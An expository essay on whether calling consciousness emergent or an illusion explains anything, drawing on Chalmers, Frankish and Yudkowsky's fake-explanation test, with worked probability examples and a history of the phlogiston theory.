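# Emergence and Illusion as Explanations of Consciousness, and the Charge That They Predict Nothing

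## What is to be explained, and what "emergent" and "illusory" mean

Consciousness here means having experiences, such as seeing a colour, hearing a clarinet or feeling a pain. Philosophers and scientists widely agree that experience depends on the brain, but disagree about how. Two common answers are that consciousness emerges from brain activity, much as a whole can have features that none of its parts has, and that consciousness is an illusion the brain produces. Critics object that both answers can be empty, because each would fit any experience and so does not explain why people have the experiences they do. It is hard to judge this objection without knowing what an account of consciousness should explain and what "emergent" and "illusion" mean, since each word is used for two quite different doctrines.

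### One case, three things to explain

The philosopher Keith Frankish uses an ordinary example in *Consciousness is not what it seems* (2025). If a woman stares at a patch of deep purple-blue for a minute and then looks at a white wall, the wall briefly looks yellow to her because her eyes have adapted to the purple-blue light. If a friend asks how the wall looks, she says it looks yellow, though she knows the paint is white.

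An account of this episode might explain why she has any experience at all, when a camera facing the same wall presumably has none. It might also explain why the experience is of yellow rather than green or a low hum, or why she says "yellow" when her friend asks. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Someone could know from the way the eye codes colour why the wall looks yellow to her and not green, yet have no idea why such coding comes with experience. Someone could trace every nerve impulse from her retina to her tongue, and so explain her words, without mentioning how the wall looks to her. And someone could be sure that brains like hers are conscious but be unable to work out what she experiences in front of this wall.

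What she says is the easiest part to observe. From here on, *report* means anything a person says, judges or is disposed to say about their own experience. The woman who keeps quiet still makes a report in this sense, since she would have said "yellow" if asked. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers also emphasizes dispositions, arguing that spoken words are the most objective data but only a superficial sign of the state behind them. Most reports are ordinary, but people also say that they cannot see how the look of yellow could be anything physical. Chalmers calls these "problem reports", and he calls the task of explaining why people make them the *meta-problem*. He thinks the puzzlement is common well beyond philosophy, but concedes that psychologists have done little work on it directly.

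It is harder to say what the reports are about. When the woman attends to her experience, she seems to find a felt quality in it, the look of yellow. Philosophers call such a quality a *phenomenal property*, or a quale (plural qualia). Other examples are the hurt of a pain and the smell of mothballs. A phenomenal property, if it exists, belongs to the experience and not to the wall, which is white throughout. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) lists the features that philosophers have ascribed to these properties. They are said to be simple, and ineffable, which means that no description can convey them to someone who has never had them. They are also said to be intrinsic, which means that the experience has them in itself, whatever its causes and effects. Finally, they are said to be private, so that nobody else can inspect them, and directly apprehended by the person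 who has them. Few people who believe in phenomenal properties need them to have all these features, and it matters a good deal which ones they are willing to give up.

Here "experience" means the state the woman is in when the wall looks yellow to her, whether or not that state has phenomenal properties. Frankish and his opponents can then agree that she has an experience of yellow while disagreeing about its nature.

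### The hard problem and the zombie

Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) draws the best-known distinction between experience and the other phenomena associated with consciousness. It sets aside a group of "easy" problems: how a system tells stimuli apart, integrates information, focuses attention, controls behaviour, accesses its own internal states and reports on them. Chalmers expects these to take a century or two of work, but they are easy by comparison because researchers know what a solution would look like. Each concerns a function, and we explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

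The *hard problem* is the question of why experience accompanies these processes at all. Chalmers argues that it would remain even if all the other problems were solved, and he uses genes as a comparison. If a biologist has shown how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, someone who replies "but you have not explained how it is a gene" has misunderstood the word "gene", because being a gene is just doing that job. But if a neuroscientist has shown how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information about colours, Chalmers thinks someone can still ask how that information is experienced without making a similar mistake.

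Chalmers applies this to a detailed theory. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because such oscillations might bind together the brain's separate pieces of information about an object, such as its colour and shape. Chalmers grants that this could turn out to be a good explanation of binding, but it leaves open why binding should come with experience. So, on his view, a theory can describe a mechanism in great detail and still not address the hard problem, because it explains something other than experience.

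Chalmers mixes two of the questions about the woman at the wall. He asks both why physical processing should give rise to an inner life at all and why the visual system's handling of certain light brings a sensation of vivid red in particular. These questions are worth separating because an account may explain the particular colour well but the existence of any experience badly. Here, "hard problem" means only the question of why there is any experience at all.

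Philosophers illustrate the hard problem with the *zombie*, an atom-for-atom duplicate of a conscious being that is physically identical to it but has no experience. The zombie twin of the woman at the wall stares at the purple-blue patch, turns round and says "it looks yellow", and the same neurons fire in the same order, but nothing looks any way to the twin. People often picture something weaker. In the LessWrong discussion under Joe Carlsmith's *Grokking illusionism* (2021), a philosopher's essay on the view that consciousness is an illusion, one reader took a zombie to be a thing that merely reproduces human input and output with "no one home". Rob Bensinger replied that the duplicate copies the whole brain and everything the brain computes. The thought experiment needs this stricter definition, because if such a duplicate is even possible, the physical facts about the woman do not guarantee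 that she has an experience. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are possible. In a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, 36% held that zombies are conceivable but not possible, and a quarter were agnostic or gave some other answer.

### "Consciousness is emergent"

To call consciousness emergent is to say that it is a property of the whole working brain and arises from the interaction of parts that are not themselves conscious. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) warns that the word expresses two quite different concepts. By his count, the other papers at the emergence workshop he was writing for split about evenly between the two.

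A property of a whole is *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and the laws that govern them, but nobody would have expected it from looking at the laws. Showing that it follows may take a long calculation or a simulation. Chalmers's example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules fix the next state of each cell. The best-known one, the Game of Life, produces "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid. Few people would foresee gliders from reading the rules, but anyone who applies the rules to the right starting position will get them.

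A property of a whole is *strongly emergent* when no one could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts and their laws. On Chalmers's first, rough definitions, most strongly emergent properties will also be surprising and so count as weakly emergent, but it is tidier to keep "weak" for cases where the deduction is possible. Chalmers believes that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. In support he mentions two thought experiments, which he defends at length elsewhere. A colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not, it seems, deduce what it is like to see red. And there seems to be no contradiction in a world of zombies, physically identical to ours but without consciousness.

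If consciousness is weakly emergent, someone who knew all the physical facts about the woman's eyes and brain, and had unlimited time to calculate, could work out that the wall looks yellow to her. If consciousness is strongly emergent, no amount of calculation would show this. The link between her brain state and the look of yellow would then need basic laws of its own, beyond the laws of physics. Chalmers calls these psychophysical laws, and notes that the British philosopher C. D. Broad had something like them in mind in the 1920s. On this view the same brain state still always comes with the same experience, but only because of natural laws, and in a world with different laws it might come with none. Calling consciousness emergent, without saying which kind, therefore leaves open whether physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is true. Weak emergence helps physicalists because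 it shows how something that looks irreducible can rest on simple laws, while strong emergence, if it exists, is a reason to think physicalism false.

### "Consciousness is an illusion"

The other answer is that phenomenal properties may be the wrong thing to look for. Frankish introduces it through psychokinesis, the alleged power to move objects by thought. An investigator faced with someone who seems to have this power could accept it and revise physics to make room for it, accept it and explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or deny that anyone has it and try to find out how the trick is done. Most theories of consciousness take one of the first two approaches to phenomenal properties, and so are forms of *realism*, the view that phenomenal properties exist, whether or not they are physical. Illusionists take the third. They replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls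 the *illusion problem*, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties.

Illusionism also has a weak and a strong form. *Weak illusionism* denies only some of what people believe about phenomenal properties. On this view, the woman's experience of yellow really has a felt quality, but that quality is a physical property of her brain state, and she is under an illusion if she thinks it is private, ineffable or intrinsic. Frankish notes that this could equally be called weak realism. *Strong illusionism* denies that there is a felt quality at all. When the woman attends to her experience, she detects some physical property, possibly a very complicated one, which introspection misrepresents as a felt quality. Frankish calls this a *quasi-phenomenal* property and compares it to whatever a conjuror really does when he seems to move a spoon by thought. He doubts that the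 weak form is stable and defends the strong one, which is what "illusionism" without a qualifier will mean here.

An afterimage is already an illusion in the ordinary sense, since the wall looks yellow but is white. Everyone accepts this, including realists. The illusionist's claim, which is easy to confuse with this one, is that the viewer's *experience* seems to have a quality, felt yellowness, that it does not have. That claim would still apply if the wall were yellow and her eyes were working normally.

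Illusionists also accept that people are conscious in the sense in which a patient under anaesthetic is not. The woman is awake, sees the wall, and can describe it and be startled by it. Frankish accepts all this, and also that she has conscious experiences, so long as the phrase leaves open whether their properties are phenomenal or only quasi-phenomenal. Consciousness, he writes, is "real but not what it seems." He even allows that there is something it is like to be her, in the sense that she represents her own experiences to herself. He admits that people are zombies in the technical sense of creatures without phenomenal properties. But he rejects the usual picture of a zombie as dark inside, because he thinks an inner life consists in just the kind of self-awareness that creates the illusion.

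Katalin Balog (2023), an opponent of illusionism, describes its strong form in *The Abolition of Phenomena* as the view that "we are not conscious at all". On her reading, illusionists hold that sadness and the scent of lavender are not like anything for the person who has them, in the usual sense of "what it is like". Part of the dispute is whether ordinary talk of what an experience is like commits a speaker to phenomenal properties. Balog thinks it does, so she holds that anyone who denies the properties denies consciousness. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his commentators, Frankish argues that this begs the question, because what everyone wants to explain is "conscious experience", and it is still open whether that involves phenomenal properties or the illusion of them.

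### The criticism and where it comes from

Critics object that "consciousness is emergent" and "consciousness is an illusion" give no reason to expect what the woman sees. Either claim would be just as compatible with a wall that looked green to her, or one that hummed. If so, neither explains why she has this experience or why she reports it, however satisfying it may be to say.

The current wording of the charge comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, who published a run of essays in 2007 on explanations that leave a phenomenon as mysterious as before. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* supplied the catchphrase. *The Futility of Emergence* criticised the noun "emergence", arguing that people who offer it as an answer can make no new predictions afterwards. Yudkowsky accepted the verb, writing that "X emerges from Y"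 is fine where Y is a specific model with parts that one can examine. He also thinks there is something to explain. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that "subjective experience is real".

The complaint against "illusion" is easier to find in later exchanges on LessWrong, where it is often mixed with the hard problem. One reader of Carlsmith's essay, J Thomas Moros, gave the example of looking out of the window at a blue sky. Moros agreed that everything going on was computation and that talk of blueness was part of a story the brain produces, but did not see how this removed the difficulty, since the experience of blue was still there. Carlsmith replied on the illusionists' behalf that it was not, because the brain's story can describe phenomenal blueness without making it exist,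 just as a story can describe unicorns without making any exist.

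## When an explanation predicts nothing

Anyone who objects that a statement would fit any experience needs a way to check this, and several of Yudkowsky's 2007 essays discuss how. A *fake explanation* is a statement that seems to explain something but would fit any outcome equally well, so it predicts nothing. People who hold one usually cannot tell by introspection, because it feels the same to them as a real explanation, so any check has to be based on what they expect to happen.

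### What to ask of an explanation

Yudkowsky's *Fake Explanations* retells a story from an online collection of science jokes. A physics instructor shows some students a metal plate standing next to a hot radiator. They touch it and find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm, and the instructor asks them why. Some suggest air currents, and others strange metals in the plate. The instructor had turned the plate round just before they came in.

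Yudkowsky is interested in the student who stammers something about heat conduction. Heat conduction is real, and anyone who understands it expects the side of the plate near the radiator to be warmer. A student who uses it to explain why that side is cooler could have said the same about either result, and Yudkowsky argues that "because of magic" would have explained it equally well. Someone who could use the physics might take a few temperature readings and work out that somebody had turned the plate two and a half minutes earlier.

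One reader defended the students, arguing that heat conduction, unlike "phlogiston" (the fire-substance of eighteenth-century chemistry), has equations behind it. Yudkowsky replied that the equations help only someone who knows and applies them, and who would therefore see that they don't predict a warm far side. So the same phrase can be an explanation when one person uses it and a fake explanation when another does. This matters for "emergent" and "illusory" because a scientist with a worked-out model may say the same sentence as someone who knows only the word.

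The most important question about an explanation, then, is what it leads a person to expect. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, also by Yudkowsky, starts with two people arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Both would expect to hear the same thing from a recorder left beside the tree, so they disagree only about the word "sound". Yudkowsky still allows beliefs that go beyond what people can see. Beliefs about gravity and a building's height are not sensations, but together they lead a person to expect a crash about five seconds after a bowling ball is dropped from a 120-metre building. Beliefs can also support one another without leading to any such expectation. Yudkowsky invents a novelist whose books are "retropositional" because they show "alienated resublimation", which is in turn the mark of retropositional books. A student could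 learn all this for a quiz and still have no idea what the next novel will be like.

The essay adds that it is even better to ask what could not happen if an explanation were true. Someone who explains the woman's yellow afterimage by calling her experience emergent, or an illusion, should be able to name a colour that the wall could not have looked to her.

It also helps to ask whether the explanation has parts that one could alter. *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* takes its main example from vitalism, the doctrine that a life force, or *élan vital*, makes living matter move. A vitalist who explained the movement of a hand by this force still could not say whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it, unless someone had already checked. The life force had no parts to adjust or take away. The explanation of the afterimage by adaptation in the eye does have parts to alter.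 If the woman stares at a patch of another colour, the wall should take on another tint, and if she only glances at the patch, the effect should be weaker. An explanation can still predict things without such parts. Newton had no mechanism by which one mass attracts another, but astronomers could use his formula to work out where to point their telescopes. A missing mechanism is therefore a reason for suspicion, though a precise law can remove it.

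The third question is whether the phenomenon is as puzzling after the explanation as it was before. Yudkowsky recalls the physician in a Molière comedy who says that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency", which only gives the effect a Latin name. This question is the least reliable of the three because it depends on how a person feels about the answer, and people can be satisfied by an empty explanation or still puzzled by a good one.

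Vitalism also shows how easy it is to apply the test unfairly. Yudkowsky says that the life force could account for any observation, but also that vitalism suffered a major blow when the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance living bodies produce, by ordinary chemistry. When a reader pointed out that a doctrine compatible with everything cannot suffer a blow, Yudkowsky conceded the point, adding that such doctrines always rule out at least one thing, the discovery of an unmysterious explanation. Vitalists who held that chemistry could never make the substances of living bodies ruled out something definite and were wrong, while those who said only that life is due to a life force ruled out almost nothing. A critic has to say which claim is the target, and the same applies to criticism of "emergent" and "illusory" as explanations of consciousness.

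### The afterimage in numbers

The test can be put in probabilities. Suppose the woman stares at the purple-blue patch and then turns to the wall, which could look yellow, red, green or purple-blue to her, or white if there is no afterimage. Someone who knows only that her experience "emerges from the brain" has no reason to favour any of these five outcomes, so gives each a probability of 0.2. Someone who knows how the eye adapts gives yellow 0.9 and each of the other four 0.025.

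The wall looks yellow. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.2, so the sighting favours the mechanism over the bare label by 4.5 to 1. Someone who was undecided between the two should now give the mechanism a probability of about 0.82. Three independent yellow sightings would give a ratio of 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91 to 1, and raise that probability to about 0.99. If the wall had looked red, the ratio would have been 0.025 to 0.2, which is 8 to 1 in favour of the label. The mechanism makes yellow very probable and red very improbable, which is why a yellow sighting supports it strongly and a red one would count heavily against it.

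Independence is a strong condition. After one yellow afterimage, someone with no theory would expect another from the same patch, so repeating the trial soon stops helping to distinguish the two hypotheses. Changing the patch each time would be better, because the mechanism would then have to yield a new colour that nobody could guess from the last result.

The figure of 0.2 comes from the ignorance of the person using the label, not from the label itself. Someone who had seen many afterimages would expect yellow whether or not they believed that experience is emergent. The fairest comparison is therefore between the same person with the label and without it. If adding "it is emergent" leaves all five of that person's probabilities unchanged, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and no afterimage of any colour can count for or against the label. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he calls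 such an explanation "a disguised hypothesis of maximum entropy". Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, and it is highest when every outcome is equally likely.

A defender can reasonably object that the five outcomes are the wrong ones, since "emergent" was meant to explain why the woman has experiences at all, not why she sees yellow. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton, writing on correlations between brain activity and conscious states, stresses that many why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than some particular other thing. Many scientific theories address only the contrast between having an experience and having none. The philosopher David Papineau notes that theories which identify consciousness with a global workspace in the brain, or with thoughts about one's own thoughts, are accounts of what it takes to be conscious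 at all, not of particular states such as pain. Even a true theory of this kind would not change the five probabilities, because the woman is conscious whichever colour she sees. Support for it would have to come from other predictions, such as which patients under anaesthetic are aware of the surgeon. So the defender may change the contrast, but must then say what we should expect about the new one if consciousness is emergent.

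### Why an empty explanation feels full

Yudkowsky's *Fake Causality* suggests why so many intelligent people have been satisfied with a label even if it adds nothing. People seem to store causal beliefs as something like a network of arrows, with one from rain to wet pavement and another from wet pavement to slipperiness. An arrow from "phlogiston" to "fire is hot" looks like any other, so nothing in the network shows that someone added it after feeling the heat.

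The mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.2 and then hears that the pavement is wet, which is three times as likely if it has rained as if it has not. The odds on rain rise from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43, and the calculation should stop there. But the person might be tempted to reason that because rain is now more likely, a wet pavement is to be expected, and the pavement is indeed wet. Treating this as new evidence and multiplying by three again gives odds of 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. Repeating the step gives 0.87, although there has still been only one report of a wet pavement.

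Yudkowsky illustrates the correct procedure with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soldiers in a line want to count themselves. If each asks a neighbour "how many soldiers do you see?" and adds the answer to his own count, he counts some men twice, including himself. If instead each soldier passes one number forward and another back, and adds the two only at the end, the total is correct. In the same way, the support that an observation gives a hypothesis has to be kept separate from the predictions the hypothesis makes. People are bad at this, and Yudkowsky thinks "hindsight bias", the tendency to feel that one knew a result all along, is the everyday name for the failure.

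Double counting alone cannot explain why an empty label looks good, because the label has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 repeatedly changes nothing. Hindsight must first raise the ratio. Before the woman turned to the wall, the believer in emergence would have given yellow a probability of 0.2. Once she reports yellow, it seems just the sort of thing that an emergent experience would be. If the believer now feels that yellow had been likely all along, say at 0.6, the ratio becomes 3 without any new information. Double counting can then raise belief in the label from 0.2 to 0.43 to 0.69, as it did with the rain.

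*Fake Causality* reports no experiments of its own, but psychologists have found a similar effect, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how things work. *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, a study from Lehigh University, describes the illusion as pervasive, especially for causal knowledge, and notes that people can break it by producing the causal explanation. This suggests that someone who thinks emergence accounts for the yellow wall can easily check their understanding by trying to write down the steps between the neurons and the yellow.

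Yudkowsky's remedy is to make theories predict "for tomorrow, not yesterday". Some readers worried that this would condemn evolutionary biology, which mostly explains the past. Others replied that a theory predicts observations, which can be new even when the event is old, as when a biologist predicts what kind of fossil will turn up in a rock nobody has opened. The reply seems right, and it also covers afterimages. People have known about them for centuries, but a theory of colour vision can still gain support by correctly predicting the afterimage of a colour combination nobody has tried.

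### Four ways to fail, and the cerebellum

A commenter in a LessWrong thread about why brain scans make people more confident in an explanation applied a similar test to consciousness. The commenter wrote that even a partial explanation must suggest practical experiments, not just thought experiments, and predict their results. The commenter said that every explanation of consciousness they had seen failed in at least one of four ways.

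Some explanations are empty labels, such as "the soul", "a spark of the divine" or "self-awareness", that give no one any idea what to expect. Others consist of denying that there is any subjective experience. The commenter granted that such a denial does restrict what one should expect, but thought that everyone's own experience refutes it at once. (Balog and Frankish disagree about whether illusionists deny experience or only a certain account of it.) Others explain only how people come to talk about their experience. The commenter's example was Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", which describes how a system made of many simple processes might come to talk to itself about itself. The objection was that feeling is more than talk, though another reader wondered whether the feeling might just be the stream of things one could say. Finally, some explanations only list correlates, the brain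 events that accompany each kind of experience. These are strong evidence that the brain is involved, but the commenter pointed out that nobody can explain how neurons produce an experience the way engineers can explain how slightly impure silicon carries out a computation.

The commenter also proposed a check that needs no philosophy, which is to compare a theory's predictions with the unconscious parts of the brain. Suppose a theory holds that control systems are conscious, where a control system is anything that, like a thermostat, acts to keep some quantity where it should be. The brain is full of such systems, and many of them run without any experience that people can report. A person lifting an arm is not aware of the separate muscles, and a person learning to juggle has no access to how the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, acquires the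 skill. So the theory is wrong about a large part of the brain, made of much the same kind of cells as the rest. The cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons, which is a problem for any theory that appeals simply to numbers or complexity. Another participant in a similar discussion answered that neuroscientists already know a good deal about how conscious and unconscious regions differ in anatomy and activity. The reply was that knowing which regions matter does not explain why they matter.

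The check is a good one, but it assumes that processing nobody reports experiencing is not experienced. Researchers draw this conclusion about the cerebellum, yet processing with no route to speech would go unreported even if it were experienced. A theorist could insist that the cerebellum has experiences of its own that the speaking person never shares. That would save the theory only by making the cerebellar case impossible to check by report, and by Yudkowsky's test a theory defended this way loses some of its content.

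The four failures also differ in what they predict. Only the empty label predicts nothing. The denial of experience, as the commenter describes it, predicts something false. Theories of talk can predict a great deal about what people will say, and a researcher with a table of correlates can correctly guess from a brain scan that someone is looking at a face. If these two still fail, they fail some requirement other than prediction. The commenter asked for predicted results from practical experiments and also for an account of how matter could produce experience at all, and a theory might supply the predictions without the account.

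### Entailment, and prediction and control

McKilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) traces this double demand to two traditions. Philosophers of mind tend to expect a good explanation to show that the thing explained follows logically from more fundamental facts. Joseph Levine holds that explanation essentially involves deduction, and Chalmers counts an explanation of consciousness as reductive only if the facts about consciousness follow logically from lower-level facts. Philosophers of science tend to expect a good model to identify a phenomenon's causes and effects, and to let researchers predict what will happen in new conditions and intervene successfully.

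The account of afterimages by adaptation meets the scientific standard but not the standard of entailment. It assigns yellow a probability of 0.9, and an experimenter can use it to produce a different colour. But no one has shown that a full description of the cells in the woman's eye and brain logically entails that the wall looks any way to her, which is why her zombie twin can seem possible. Strong emergence is a more extreme case. Scientists might one day write down Chalmers's psychophysical laws and use them to predict every experience anyone has, and the account would still fail the standard of entailment.

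The physical facts may also entail an experience that we cannot predict. Even if consciousness is weakly emergent, someone who knows only this, and cannot derive the experience from the physical facts, cannot predict what colour the wall will look.

A premise can entail a fact without explaining it, as when Molière's physician says that a drug puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep. Philosophers of mind therefore ask for entailment from *more fundamental* facts. For consciousness, these are physical facts described without mentioning experience, which rules out premises such as "this brain state has the property of feeling yellow."

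Critics of "emergent" and "illusory" often shift from one standard to the other. The complaint that the word does not tell anyone to expect yellow is about prediction, while the complaint that experience remains as mysterious as before is about entailment, or perhaps only a feeling of understanding. McKilliam uses a child's question to show how little that feeling proves. A four-year-old who is told that snowflakes have six sides because of the angle between the hydrogen atoms in a water molecule hears something true but feels no wiser. She may be quite satisfied to hear that elves who like the number six make them. The philosopher J. D. Trout, whom McKilliam quotes, blames the sense of understanding for people's long-held belief in demonic possession and the four humours. Others, including Lipton, think it is a useful guide in many cases, but even they agree that a good explanation can lack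 it and a bad one can have it. So if a theory of consciousness predicts well, the mystery that remains is weak evidence that the theory is empty.

Some writers go further and say that the hard problem is hard only for people who insist on entailment, since biologists and psychologists manage without it. McKilliam thinks this sidesteps the problem. Explanations elsewhere in science are rarely full deductions, but the higher-level facts still seem to follow from the lower-level ones. Facts about consciousness do not seem to follow in this way, even if we stop demanding entailment.

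The standard of prediction and control can be hard to apply to consciousness, because someone has to find out whether the prediction came true. This is easy with the afterimage, because the woman says "yellow" and nearly everyone trusts her. It is much harder with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess well above chance what is there. Ian Phillips holds that they do see, faintly, and are too cautious to say so, while Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau disagree. As McKilliam points out, there is no consciousness meter to settle the matter, so researchers may use their favoured theories to decide what the patients experience, and then count the result as support for those theories.

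## What phlogiston explained, and the two ways it is used as a comparison

Most eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. In *Fake Causality*, Yudkowsky uses phlogiston as his example of an explanation that fits everything. Writers on consciousness have since compared two different things to it. Critics of "emergence" and "illusion" say that these words are empty in the way that "phlogiston" was. People who deny that there are qualia say that the idea of qualia will be abandoned, as phlogiston was. Both groups make assumptions about how the chemists used the idea, and historians of chemistry have found that the chemists did more with it than the popular story suggests.

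### Burning, rusting and the weight of metals

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German professor of medicine who died in 1734, coined the name from the Greek word for "combustible" and built the theory on the work of an earlier writer, Johann Joachim Becher. In Stahl's theory, anything that can burn contains phlogiston and loses it in burning, so ash is wood that has lost its phlogiston. Most metals turn into a dull powder when they rust or are heated in air. Chemists called this powder a *calx* (plural calces), and we now call it a metal oxide. Stahl took the change from metal to calx to be a kind of burning in which phlogiston leaves the metal, and smelting to be the same change in reverse. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so he reasoned that it must be rich in phlogiston, and that heating an ore with charcoal puts phlogiston back into it and produces metal.

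Stahl had experiments to support this. Molten tin forms a skin of ash, but stirring in a little oil, pitch or animal fat turns the ash back into tin. Stahl also heated vitriolic (sulphuric) acid, which does not burn, with charcoal, which does, and got sulphur, which burns very well. It looked as if the power to burn had passed from the charcoal to the acid. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, call this one rational interpretation given what chemists knew, although it assumed that the power to burn belongs to a particular kind of substance.

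The phlogiston theory had trouble explaining changes in weight. Robert Boyle had confirmed in the seventeenth century that metals get heavier when they turn into calces, and iron can gain more than a third of its weight. If a metal loses phlogiston in the process, its calx ought to be lighter. Stahl gave several explanations, including that a calx is heavier because it is denser than the metal, although Boyle had known that calces are less dense. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston has a natural lightness, so that a body weighs less when it contains some. A critic pointed out that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would be against him.

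Two French chemists revised the theory in other ways. Antoine Baumé suggested that as phlogiston leaves the metal, nearly pure fire replaces it and accounts for the extra weight. Pierre-Joseph Macquer identified phlogiston with the matter of light and accepted that the metal absorbs air as this matter leaves.

Macquer was trying to accommodate Antoine Lavoisier's experiments. In 1773 Lavoisier had used a large lens to heat metals in measured quantities of air, and found that the metal gained exactly as much weight as the air lost. He later argued that nothing need leave the metal, and that it combines with a part of the air that he named oxygen.

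### Lavoisier's two complaints

Lavoisier attacked the theory in a paper he read to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1783, which Best (2015) translated in full in *Lavoisier's "Reflections on phlogiston" I*. In its best-known line, he calls phlogiston "a veritable Proteus that changes form at each instant", after the Greek sea god who could take any shape. Chemists gave it weight in one explanation and none in the next, and said it could or could not pass through glass as the case required.

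Lavoisier's argument about charcoal shows how this happened. When pure charcoal burns in oxygen inside a sealed vessel, the vessel's weight doesn't change, but the gas inside becomes heavier by exactly the weight of the charcoal. So something with weight has left the charcoal and stayed in the vessel, while heat and light, which have no detectable weight, have escaped through the glass. Stahl's followers used the name phlogiston for both the matter that stayed and the heat and light that escaped. They also held that phlogiston makes substances caustic, yet metals, which were supposed to be full of it, are mostly not caustic, and their calces often are. Some chemists answered that a calx corrodes things because it tends to take back the phlogiston it has lost. Either the presence or the absence of phlogiston could then explain why a substance was caustic, and an explanation that would fit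 either result is fake in the strict sense.

Much of the paper, however, argues that particular versions of the theory are false. If phlogiston is the matter of light, as Macquer believed, then sunlight focused on a calx should turn it into metal. It does so for gold, silver and mercury, but other calces just melt into a kind of glass. Macquer's answer was that the metal does form, but the surrounding air turns it straight back into calx. Lavoisier therefore repeated the experiment in air without oxygen, where that could not happen, and still got no metal. Lavoisier could also check Baumé's theory that weighty fire enters through the glass. If it did, a sealed vessel with metal inside would get heavier as the metal turned to calx, and it does not.

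Lavoisier complained that phlogiston could be made to fit any result and also that it conflicted with some results. No single version of the theory can have both faults, so the complaints must apply to different uses of the word. The first applies to those who used "phlogiston" to mean whatever each case required. The second applies to Macquer and Baumé, whose claims were definite enough to be wrong.

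### Priestley's prediction

According to Yudkowsky's *Fake Causality*, nobody used phlogiston to predict the outcome of a chemical change. Chemists used it to explain results they had already seen, and the essay says the theory ruled out no result. Yudkowsky's example is a flame that goes out in a closed container, which chemists explained by saying the air had become saturated with phlogiston. He seems to be right about this case, because Stahl already knew from Boyle that a closed space supports only a limited amount of burning and used saturation to explain it. One reader objected that the theory did make a falsifiable prediction, namely that phlogiston has mass, and that chemists abandoned the theory for this reason.

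In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Hasok Chang gives a better counterexample, which he takes from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. By the early 1780s the English chemist Joseph Priestley believed that phlogiston was the same thing as "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen. If so, a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and turn into metal. In 1783 Priestley used a large burning lens to heat minium, a red calx of lead, in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water. The calx turned into lead, and the water rose in the vessel as the gas disappeared. Priestley concluded that the calx was absorbing what all chemists called phlogiston.

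This was a real test by the standard of expectation, since Priestley made his prediction before seeing the result. Suppose that a chemist who accepted his theory gave lead a 0.9 probability of appearing, and a chemist with no theory gave it 0.3. The appearance of lead would then favour phlogiston by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1.

The same experiment soon became evidence for the other side. Henry Cavendish had found that inflammable air and oxygen produce water when they explode together. Lavoisier inferred that water is a compound of the two, and that Priestley must have made some without noticing when oxygen from the calx combined with the inflammable air. This is also the modern account. The water would have been hard to spot in a vessel standing over water, but when Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found water.

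Priestley still did not give up, and adopted Cavendish's new version of the theory, in which inflammable air is water with phlogiston added and oxygen is water with phlogiston taken away. When they combine, the phlogiston balances out, leaving water. Cavendish thought that this explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did, and that it would be very hard to decide between them by experiment. Musgrave credits Lavoisier with predicting that iron filings left in water would rust and give off hydrogen, but Chang points out that Cavendish could have predicted the same. In Cavendish's theory, the iron gives its phlogiston to the water, so the iron becomes calx and the water becomes inflammable air. The filings therefore favoured neither theory. The science writer Philip Ball calls phlogiston the mirror image of oxygen, which is why it was so hard to discredit.

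### How good was the theory?

Historians agree that phlogiston was more than an empty label, but disagree about how much it explained. Chang stresses that critics should always compare it with Lavoisier's rival theory, which had its own failures. Lavoisier thought that a fire's heat comes from oxygen gas, which releases a fluid called caloric as it condenses. But caloric was as unobservable as phlogiston, and gunpowder burns well without oxygen gas. Lavoisier also thought that all acids contain oxygen, and predicted that chemists would one day extract it from what we now call hydrochloric acid, which contains none. To the charge that phlogiston was a Proteus, Chang replies that a chemist who holds one version of a theory has no reason to give it up just because others hold different versions. This answers the complaint that Baumé and Macquer disagreed, but it doesn't defend a chemist who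 used two kinds of phlogiston to explain one piece of burning charcoal.

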